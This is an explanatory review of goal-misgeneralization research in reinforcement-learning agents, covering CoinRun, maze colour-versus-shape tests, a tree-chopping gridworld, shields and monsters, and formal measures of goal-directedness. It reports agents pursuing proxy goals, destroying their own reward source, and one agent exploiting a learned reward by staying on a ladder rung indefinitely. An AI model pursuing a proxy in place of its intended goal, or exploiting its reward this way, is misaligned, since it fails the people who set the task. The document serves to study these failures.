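They describe the behaviour but don't report how often it occurred, and they didn't compare the agent with hand-written programs. They do show that its average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but the two sets of levels differ, so the drop alone doesn't show how much reward the agent lost to the habit. An agent that collects useless keys first can still open all the chests afterwards if it has time. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps would reduce the value of the next chest by about 10%. Chasing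 the icons did more harm, because the agent never got to the remaining chests.

### When the reward pays for the subgoal

A designer can produce similar behaviour by rewarding the subgoal directly. The fault is then in the reward and is not goal misgeneralization, but the comparison helps show when pursuing a subgoal does the most damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that confuse how good a situation is in itself with how much reward is likely to follow from it.

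Let r be the true reward for being in a situation and V the situation's long-run value under the best policy. A reward confuses the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V

At β = 0 this is the true reward, and at β = 1 the agent's reward is the value itself.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1. The agent can stay there for any number of steps or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

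Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward for the intermediate state to 5. Moving on then earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent that maximizes the mistaken reward therefore never goes to the goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

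Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however slight the confusion is. For any fixed minimum degree of confusion above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the mistaken reward gets the worst possible true reward. The example depends on an environment where the agent cannot reach the goal often but can easily stay at or return to a step that is valuable only because it leads there.

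They find the same pattern in a 2018 experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent was trained with a reward function learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned function rewarded it for reaching the top of the ladder, and finishing the level would have ended the game and all further reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

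The theorem concerns rewards, but an agent that had learned the same mistaken objective from a correct reward would face the same choice. The damage depends partly on whether the subgoal runs out. A maze contains a limited number of keys, and a chess opponent has only fifteen pieces and pawns besides the king. Once they are gone, an agent that also gives the real goal some value can pursue it. The key icons in the display were an exception, because the agent could never collect them and so could keep trying until the episode ended.

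### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Keys and Chests, the experimenters changed the levels between training and testing, but in a game that Shah and colleagues built, the agent changes its own situation by playing well. It moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. Each apple earns 1 point. If the agent has no shield when a monster catches it, the agent loses 1 point and the monster survives to attack again. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster.

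Shields never earn a reward, but they are very useful while there are monsters, because one shield can prevent several losses. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless and the agent should collect only apples.

Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had hardly any experience of a grid without them. In those episodes, an agent would have done well whether it always preferred shields to apples or did so only while there were monsters.

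In the long test episodes, agents trained for 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained for 200. They collected fewer shields than an agent that always put shields first would, but they did not adjust fully to the absence of monsters. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. They had met grids without monsters, where they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

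The averages are fairly reliable. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes. The agents could see the whole grid, including any monsters, and they earned rewards for eating some apples during training. So agents trained on short episodes had information about what earned a reward, but they could score well without making full use of it.

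Training and testing used the same rules and starting layout, but the test episodes were longer. Given more time, the agents destroyed the monsters and so created a situation in which their preference for shields no longer made sense. A chess program that pursued captures could do something similar. As it got better at taking pieces, it would more often face a nearly bare king, when a capture is most likely to cause stalemate.

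The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization. In an early version of this one, the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster.

### Trees, and training that never stops

One possible remedy is to let the agent keep learning after training, so that it can correct a wrong goal when that goal starts to reduce its reward. Shah and colleagues tested one such agent, the tree-chopper that eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. It worked on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and earned 1 point for each tree it chopped. There were no episodes, no separate test and no way to reset the grid.

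Whenever fewer than ten trees were standing, a new one could appear with probability

r = max( r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10) )

where n is the number of trees left, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With seven trees left, the probability is about 0.26. With three it is 0.17, and with one it is still 0.09. With none it falls to one in a million, so cutting down the last tree is far more costly than cutting down any of the others.

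At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, its reward rose to a peak. At that point it still went after trees when only one to three were left, and it soon cleared most of its grids completely. It then got almost no reward for a long period. Later it learned to leave the last few trees alone, the trees recovered, and it settled into chopping sustainably. Runs from other random starts followed the same course.

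The agent recovered under favourable conditions. The experimenters ran 256 copies of the grid at once, all feeding the same learning process. On a single bare grid, a new tree would take a million steps on average to appear, but if all 256 were bare, a tree would appear on one of them about every 3,900 steps. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, but none grew back and the agent never recovered.

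The original code is not public. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, a 2024 project report, describes a version of the game rebuilt from the published account. An agent started learning to chop trees in this version, but the report came before any attempt to reproduce the deforestation in a full training run.

Shah and colleagues count the deforestation as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as training and the present moment as the test. Until its reward peaked, the agent was too clumsy to exhaust the trees, so chopping faster always earned more reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with two goals, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once the agent became skilled enough to exhaust the trees, the two goals required different behavior.

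This could also be seen as a capability failure. The agent had not experienced a bare grid, so it may not have known that trees would stop growing back. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent with a wrong goal must already be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn to do it quickly. It is unclear whether this agent meets that condition. It took a long time to learn to chop sustainably, but it must have spent much of that time with hardly any trees to learn from. The shield experiment is a clearer example of a wrong goal, because those agents could still collect apples competently.

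The experiment supports continual training as a way to correct a wrong goal, but not to prevent the first failure. The agent's reward did not discourage it from destroying trees until most of them were gone, and it could learn from the mistake only because some trees came back. A chess program in training can recover from a stalemate more easily, because the stalemate affects only one game and the next starts with all the pieces on the board. An agent cannot correct its goal this way if its mistake is permanent or ends its training.

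Further training can also leave a wrong goal in place if pursuing that goal doesn't reduce reward during the new training. In the maze experiments of Brown and Young, agents trained on one target and then another still valued features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. In this comparison, the mazes in the second stage contained only the new target, so agents lost no reward by still valuing the old one.

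## Proxies of place and appearance: CoinRun and the mazes

Keys and shields help an agent earn reward, at least for a while. A proxy can also be the place where the reward was in training, or a feature of its appearance. Langosco and colleagues tested proxies of place and appearance in 2021 and 2022, using the platform game CoinRun and two versions of a maze game, all adapted from Procgen. These were the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in trained agents.

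### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

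The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent of the same kind jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

An agent's score alone doesn't clearly show whether it is seeking the coin, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

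Another check is to make the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each, the agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not they could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if it had ignored the coin. The coin may therefore have had some influence on that agent, though the agent still usually ran past it.

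Longer training on the same levels doesn't seem to help. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also tested a published CoinRun network that other researchers had trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long. It ignored the moved coin in the same way. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels did reduce the failure.

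### What the critic valued

The published network came from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an article about what a CoinRun agent detects on screen. It used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image raises or lowers a network's output. On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of success. In one frame the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

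When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. They had trouble interpreting this result. On ordinary levels, one feature of the network had clearly detected coins, but on the altered levels, several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground.

In a comment, Jacob Hilton, the 2020 article's first author, pointed out two weaknesses. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun than the one the network had trained on. The experimenters had used the altered levels both to choose which features to display and to measure the features' effects, so the display might have left out a coin feature that merely had a weaker effect.

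Langosco and colleagues tested the critic more directly in their 2022 paper. They collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate. The estimate was very sensitive to the end wall and occasionally somewhat sensitive to the coin, enemies and saws. They used only the size of these responses because the direction was hard to interpret. For example, saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, although touching one ends the level. They concluded from the maps that the wall mattered more than the coin, but they couldn't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

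The image comparison is stronger evidence because it varied the presence of the coin directly. It doesn't quite agree with the jump from 95% to 98% in the 2020 article. But that jump came from one frame and a different network, and an effect of that size could disappear in an average. The false coin was also next to a wall, where the coin always was in training. Since the wall was always there, the critic did not need the coin to make good predictions in training.

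### Through the wall

An agent whose goal is to reach the end wall and one that just moves right behave identically, because the wall stops them both. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept moving right.

The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the end wall and fell once it had passed through. If the actor had followed that estimate, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, with the critic valuing the end wall and the actor moving right.

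This is possible because the critic affects the actor only during training, and the actor chooses its moves without it. On the training levels, moving right brought the agent closer to the coin, so training tended to reinforce those moves. The episode ended at the coin, so the actor never had to learn to stop.

The critic had to learn to track how far along the level the agent was, which the actor could mostly do without. Training discounted later rewards, so a coin 200 steps away was worth about 18% less than one within reach. An agent near the start also had more obstacles left to survive.

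*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept good ones and reject defective ones. The actor only has to tell the two apart, but the critic also has to track how many parts are left, because that affects how much reward the agent can still earn.

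They then trained PPO agents on Procgen games, giving the actor and critic either a shared network or separate ones, and measured what information each network kept. Compared with a shared network, the separate actor network kept 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 23% more about which action it had just taken. The separate critic network kept 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action. This supports the idea that the actor and critic need different information from the same image. It only partly explains the CoinRun result, because that agent's actor and critic shared all but their final layers.

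The experiment also put the agent in the space beyond the wall, which it could never have reached in training. The actor may therefore have had only a habit of moving right that nothing had ever interrupted, rather than a preference for moving right over staying at the wall. Either way, anyone who used the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could produce a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct values.

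### Cheese in the corner, and a moving guide

In the first maze game, the agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then placed it at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea of a navigation task with a misleading location to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger.

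jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the agents in CoinRun and this maze had learned the simplest rule for choosing actions, such as moving as far right as possible. One commenter objected that reaching the corner of a maze is considerably more complicated than always moving right. The passages differ from maze to maze, so the agent sometimes has to move away from the corner to get there. That makes the maze a better example of a skill serving the wrong goal. An agent that has learned to find a route to one place has most of what it needs to find a route to the cheese.

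An agent can also learn to go to a target that moves. The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues tested had learned to go wherever its partner went. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent could remember the correct order and continue alone, so it had learned to do more than follow.

In the test, the partner stayed for the whole episode, and the world was 32 metres square with five spheres. Shah and colleagues ran 100 episodes with each kind of partner. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite the losses. Training had given it little reason to judge a partner by past rewards, because its training partners always visited the spheres in the correct order.

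### A yellow gem or a red line

In the second maze game, Langosco and colleagues put the target, a yellow diagonal line, in random places, so no location could serve as a proxy. In the test mazes, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the target's colour and its shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

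Whether this counts as a wrong goal depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted lines, the agent learned the wrong goal, but the training reward didn't indicate which feature mattered. In CoinRun, by contrast, the rule for earning reward was the same in training and testing, and the agent missed rewards it could have earned.

The 89% figure is also less informative than it looks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game draws its image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the gem invisible in about 20% and the red line invisible in about half, so the agent could not have chosen the line on sight in those levels.

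Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove this problem. The agent could see the shapes, and the mazes were five squares by five with no dead ends, so it could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test each on 1,000 mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one moving at random.

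The experimenters first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as agents had in 2022. But when the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The proposed explanation is based on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. A green line on a black background doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid would detect only the gem and go to it. Agents that rely on the green grid would detect both objects, and these seem to be the ones that chose the line. If so, an apparent preference for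 colour may often be a failure to detect the other object, and shape may decide the choice when the agent detects both.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. They measured how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red line and used that to predict how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which supports their explanation but leaves 44% unexplained. They also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red grid shows such a line, so they expected these agents to have no colour preference. When the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why.

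Rare preferences also appeared by chance. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Researchers testing only a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

### From training history to preference

In 2026, Brown and Young studied colour and shape more systematically. Their targets came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), making 12 objects. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on one of eight second targets, giving 108 agents. The other 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least some of their mazes. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, for 24 objects in all.

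The scores that predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties, were Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Training had never required an agent to choose between two rewarded objects, so it had no direct reason to produce such consistent rankings.

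Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But which feature mattered more depended on the target. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

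In individual agents, early goals persisted and hindered the learning of later ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it also came to value crosses. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young call the method behind their small predictive model latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. For an agent trained without distractors, it works as follows:

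1. Describe each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not.
2. Calculate the object's value v = φ · Sw, where S is the saliency matrix. All ten numbers in w start at the same value, w₀.
3. Convert the target's value into the probability that the agent reaches it before time runs out, Π = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Take 100 small steps that change w so as to increase J = Π + τ · h(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π).
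5. If there is a second training stage, repeat the last two steps for the new target, starting from the current w.
6. For a test with objects a and b, predict that the agent reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 represents the chance that it reaches neither.

The first term of J increases as the agent becomes more likely to reach the target. The second term is larger when the outcome is less certain, so it stops the target's value from growing without limit. The terms balance when v = 1/τ.

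Brown and Young adjusted S, τ and w₀ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the observed choices. These amount to 57 numbers, shared by all the agents. They measured error as the average of Σ p̂ · log(p̂/p), where p̂ is the observed share of each outcome, p is its predicted probability, and the sum covers the three possible outcomes.

Their fitted τ was 0.698, so a trained target has a value of about 1.43. Running the steps with the fitted numbers gives these values for three features:

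| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The last row shows persistence and blocking. The value of diamonds hardly changes during the second stage. Red is already worth 0.67 after the first stage, so the red cross needs a smaller increase to reach 1.43. Red and cross share that increase, and crosses end up at 0.28 instead of 1.63.

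With the same numbers, the model also reproduces the difference between the two agents trained on a single target. It predicts that the red-diamond agent, offered a red plus and a blue diamond, reaches the plus first 48% of the time and the diamond first 23%. It predicts that the red-cross agent, offered a red plus and a blue cross, reaches the plus first 12% of the time and the cross first 57%. The same saliencies can therefore lead one agent to follow colour and another to follow shape.

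Across all agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties. When Brown and Young removed the cases where the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest, accuracy fell to 79.03%. A version that used only the last training stage did worse, at 77.28% on the first measure, so an agent's earlier training matters.

These accuracies are for the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model did almost as well on agents whose training histories they left out of the fitting. Its average error was 0.153 on those agents and 0.151 on all the agents together. Treating all three outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. The lowest error possible for any model that adds separate values for colour and shape was 0.125, and reaching it required fitting each agent's choices individually. The model therefore achieved nearly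 90% of the improvement possible for a model of that kind.

The assumption that colour and shape simply add up suits this game, where every object has one colour and one shape, but it may not suit a game like chess, where a feature's value depends heavily on the rest of the position. For example, a pawn close to promotion can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can stop it. Brown and Young also note that they tested at most two stages of training.

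### Colour in 2022, shape in 2026

The 2022 agent followed colour and the 2026 agents mostly followed shape, but the experiments differed in several ways that could affect which feature an agent follows.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size in squares | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Image the agent received, in pixels | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
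| Width of a square, in pixels | 2–3 in the largest mazes | about 13 | 16 |
| Training targets | yellow line | mostly yellow or white lines | 12 objects in black, red or blue |
| Training steps per stage | 200 million | 10 million for the first 100 agents | 3 million |
| Usual preference | colour | colour, but it varied with the test colours and the random seed | shape |

The most obvious difference is how well the agent could see shapes. In the largest mazes of 2022, a line or gem that remained visible took up only one to four pixels, too few to show much of its shape, while Brown and Young's objects filled squares 16 pixels wide. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most agents in the 2023 experiment could see the shapes clearly and still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

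The target's colour probably mattered too. The agents that most clearly favoured colour had trained on yellow, which appears in two of the three colour grids, so an agent could rely on one grid and fail to detect a red or green object. Brown and Young's red and blue each appear in only one grid. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on a red line, the agents split about evenly between colour and shape. The backgrounds also differed. The 2022 mazes had textured ones, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that removing the textures changed how agents chose between a green line and a yellow gem.

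The networks also differed in design, though both were convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters. Brown and Young cite earlier studies in which such networks tended to classify images by shape rather than colour, and they think this explains their result. That tendency can't determine the outcome by itself, because the 2022 agent also had a convolutional network.

The two studies also measured preference differently. Langosco and colleagues tested one target with one pair of objects, while Brown and Young averaged over many targets and pairs. If Brown and Young had trained only on a red diamond, they would have reported that colour outweighed shape.

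No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time. A direct test would keep Brown and Young's network and mazes but vary only the size of the objects, then only the colour of the target. It would also need many random seeds for each condition, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the preference of any one agent, including the one trained on the red diamond.

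## Telling a wrong goal from incompetence by watching play

A maze with a yellow gem and a red line makes an agent trained on yellow lines choose between colour and shape. The same method can help show whether a program that fails in an unusual position is pursuing a proxy skilfully or playing badly.

### Building the test

A tester first guesses the proxy, such as capturing pieces, and then collects situations in which the proxy and the intended objective call for different moves. Ordinary training games may contain no such situations. The tester then compares the program's moves with those of three reference players: one that plays to win, one that plays to capture pieces, and one that moves at random.

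Suppose a tester has 20 chess positions with about 25 legal moves each. In every position one move gives checkmate and one capture throws away the win. A random player would choose the capture less than once on average, so a program that chooses it 16 times isn't playing at random. The tester also needs results from ordinary positions:

| Program | Wins in ordinary positions | Wins in distinguishing positions | Captures in distinguishing positions |
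|---|---|---|---|
| Plays to win | many | many | few |
| Plays to capture | many | few | many |
| Has lost its skill everywhere | few | few | about as many as a random player |
| Has lost its skill only in unusual positions | many | few | about as many as a random player |

We can tell the second program from the fourth by counting captures, but not by counting wins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made both checks on their agents. They measured the true reward on 256 ordinary levels, where the agents played capably. On the distinguishing levels, they also scored the agents by the proxy, which they had never used as a reward in training, and found that the agents still had enough skill to pursue it.

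Situations that can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence may also be harder than ordinary ones, so a good test includes controls of equal difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids presented as text. The model had to reach a goal square, and they compared its moves with the shortest routes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

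They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. Each grid also had a twin without the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a player with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with only about 100 pairs, that difference could be chance. The test shows that the model is attracted to a useless subgoal, but nobody has traced this to its training.

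Two proxies can also lead to the same behaviour in a test that separates both from the intended objective. The CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level fitted both "reach the wall" and "move right" until Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. A tester therefore needs situations in which the candidate proxies lead to different behaviour. In chess, "capture pieces" and "increase the material lead" would both lead a program to take an undefended knight. A choice between capturing a pawn and promoting one would separate them. The capture gains one point and the promotion gains eight, so a program that counts material should promote. Neither move requires looking ahead, so if two programs chose differently, a difference in skill would be an unlikely explanation.

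### Agents and devices

In these tests, the tester has to judge what counts as skilful pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues tried to replace that judgement with a calculation based on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The calculation compares describing a system as a device, by a rule that gives its output for each input, with describing it as an agent, by the goal it pursues. The better description is the one that predicts the system's behaviour more accurately, after allowing for how many alternatives of its kind there are.

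Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plays well even without search. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short.

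Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and moves in one episode. Let R be a possible objective, d a possible device and η the weight that each receives before anyone sees the behaviour. The two descriptions then give the trajectory these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over all objectives R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over all devices d

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

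P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new situations and its trajectories τ there are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing some objective, p_agt(τ), than if it is mapping inputs to outputs without one, p_dev(τ). The same calculation ranks the possible objectives, because the weight of each objective R after observing τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R), the probability of that trajectory under R times R's prior weight.

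They tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible objectives were to reach each accessible square, all with equal weight. The calculation assumes that an agent takes the shortest route to its square but slips with some probability ε, and it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device sees only its own last move and the type of square ahead of it. Langosco and colleagues generated four types of trajectory, all from random starting squares:

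- In-distribution: the goal is in its usual place, and the player takes the shortest path to it.
- Goal misgeneralization: the goal has moved, but the player takes the shortest path to the old place.
- Capability failure: the goal is in its usual place, but the player moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the one route it has memorized, it follows that route to the goal.
- Robust: the goal has moved, and the player takes the shortest path to the new place.

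In their results, a smaller number in the two middle columns means a better prediction:

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing player, the agent description gives the observed moves a probability about eight million times higher than the device description does. The calculation correctly classifies the capability failure as a non-agent. It doesn't separate the misgeneralizing player from the robust one, so the definition must also require low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be. The experimenters also designed the four players to be clear cases, so the result is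 weak evidence of how well the calculation would sort trained networks.

The answer also depends on which devices are on the list. Suppose a player walks ten squares to the right across an empty floor and stops at the wall. "It was heading for that square" is one of about 400 possible goals, while the rule "after a move to the right, if the next square is empty, move right again" appears in a quarter of all devices. Both predict the ten moves equally well, so the device description is about 100 times more probable. An actor that had only learned to move right, as the one in CoinRun may have, could count as a device on open ground and as an agent only where obstacles made its route more complicated.

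### A definition without rewards or priors

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little further training, or a suitable prompt, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without that help. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

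The condition about capability matters for a chess network that captures expertly but never gives mate. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the network misgeneralizes because it pursues a goal and earns low reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it misgeneralizes only if it could quickly learn to mate. A tester could check this by training the network and an untrained copy on the same mating positions and comparing how fast they improve. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it does not specify how quick the improvement has to be.

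They also required their examples to show a near-optimal score on some "non-trivial task". Without this condition, every program would count as having a goal, since every program scores perfectly on the task of making the moves it makes. They don't say precisely what makes a task trivial.

One of their examples involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

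### Scoring play against a stated goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no classification with a score for each candidate goal. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the program's moves can be predicted by assuming it has that goal than by guessing at random.

The predictions come from a model player that chooses move d in situation s with probability

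π_β(d | s) = exp(β · Q(s, d)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, d′))

The sum runs over all available moves d′. Q measures how well a move serves the candidate goal U, taking into account how the model player will continue. The number β sets how reliably the player prefers better moves. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. For any given level of success, this is the most random player that achieves it, so it builds in as few other assumptions as possible. If n is the number of available moves, the score of a policy π is

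MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions in an episode and E_π is the average over the policy's own play.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally often, and makes one move. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model player that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

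The same calculation can separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Suppose that in training the cheese was always on the right, and compare the scores for two candidate goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the right-hand side:

| Mouse | Place of the cheese | Score for cheese | Score for the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always moves right | left or right | 0 | 0.69 |
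| Always moves towards the cheese | left or right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves at random | left or right | 0 | 0 |

During training, a mouse scores the same on both goals. Once the cheese can appear on either side, a mouse with the wrong goal still scores high on one of the two goals, while a mouse without a goal scores zero on both.

A high score doesn't always mean success. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version of the score that would be negative in that case.

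Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues showed this on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushed the player off course. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, a perfect player's goal-directedness score fell, because more policies would have reached the area without aiming for it. For the same reason, chess positions in which only a few moves win are better tests.

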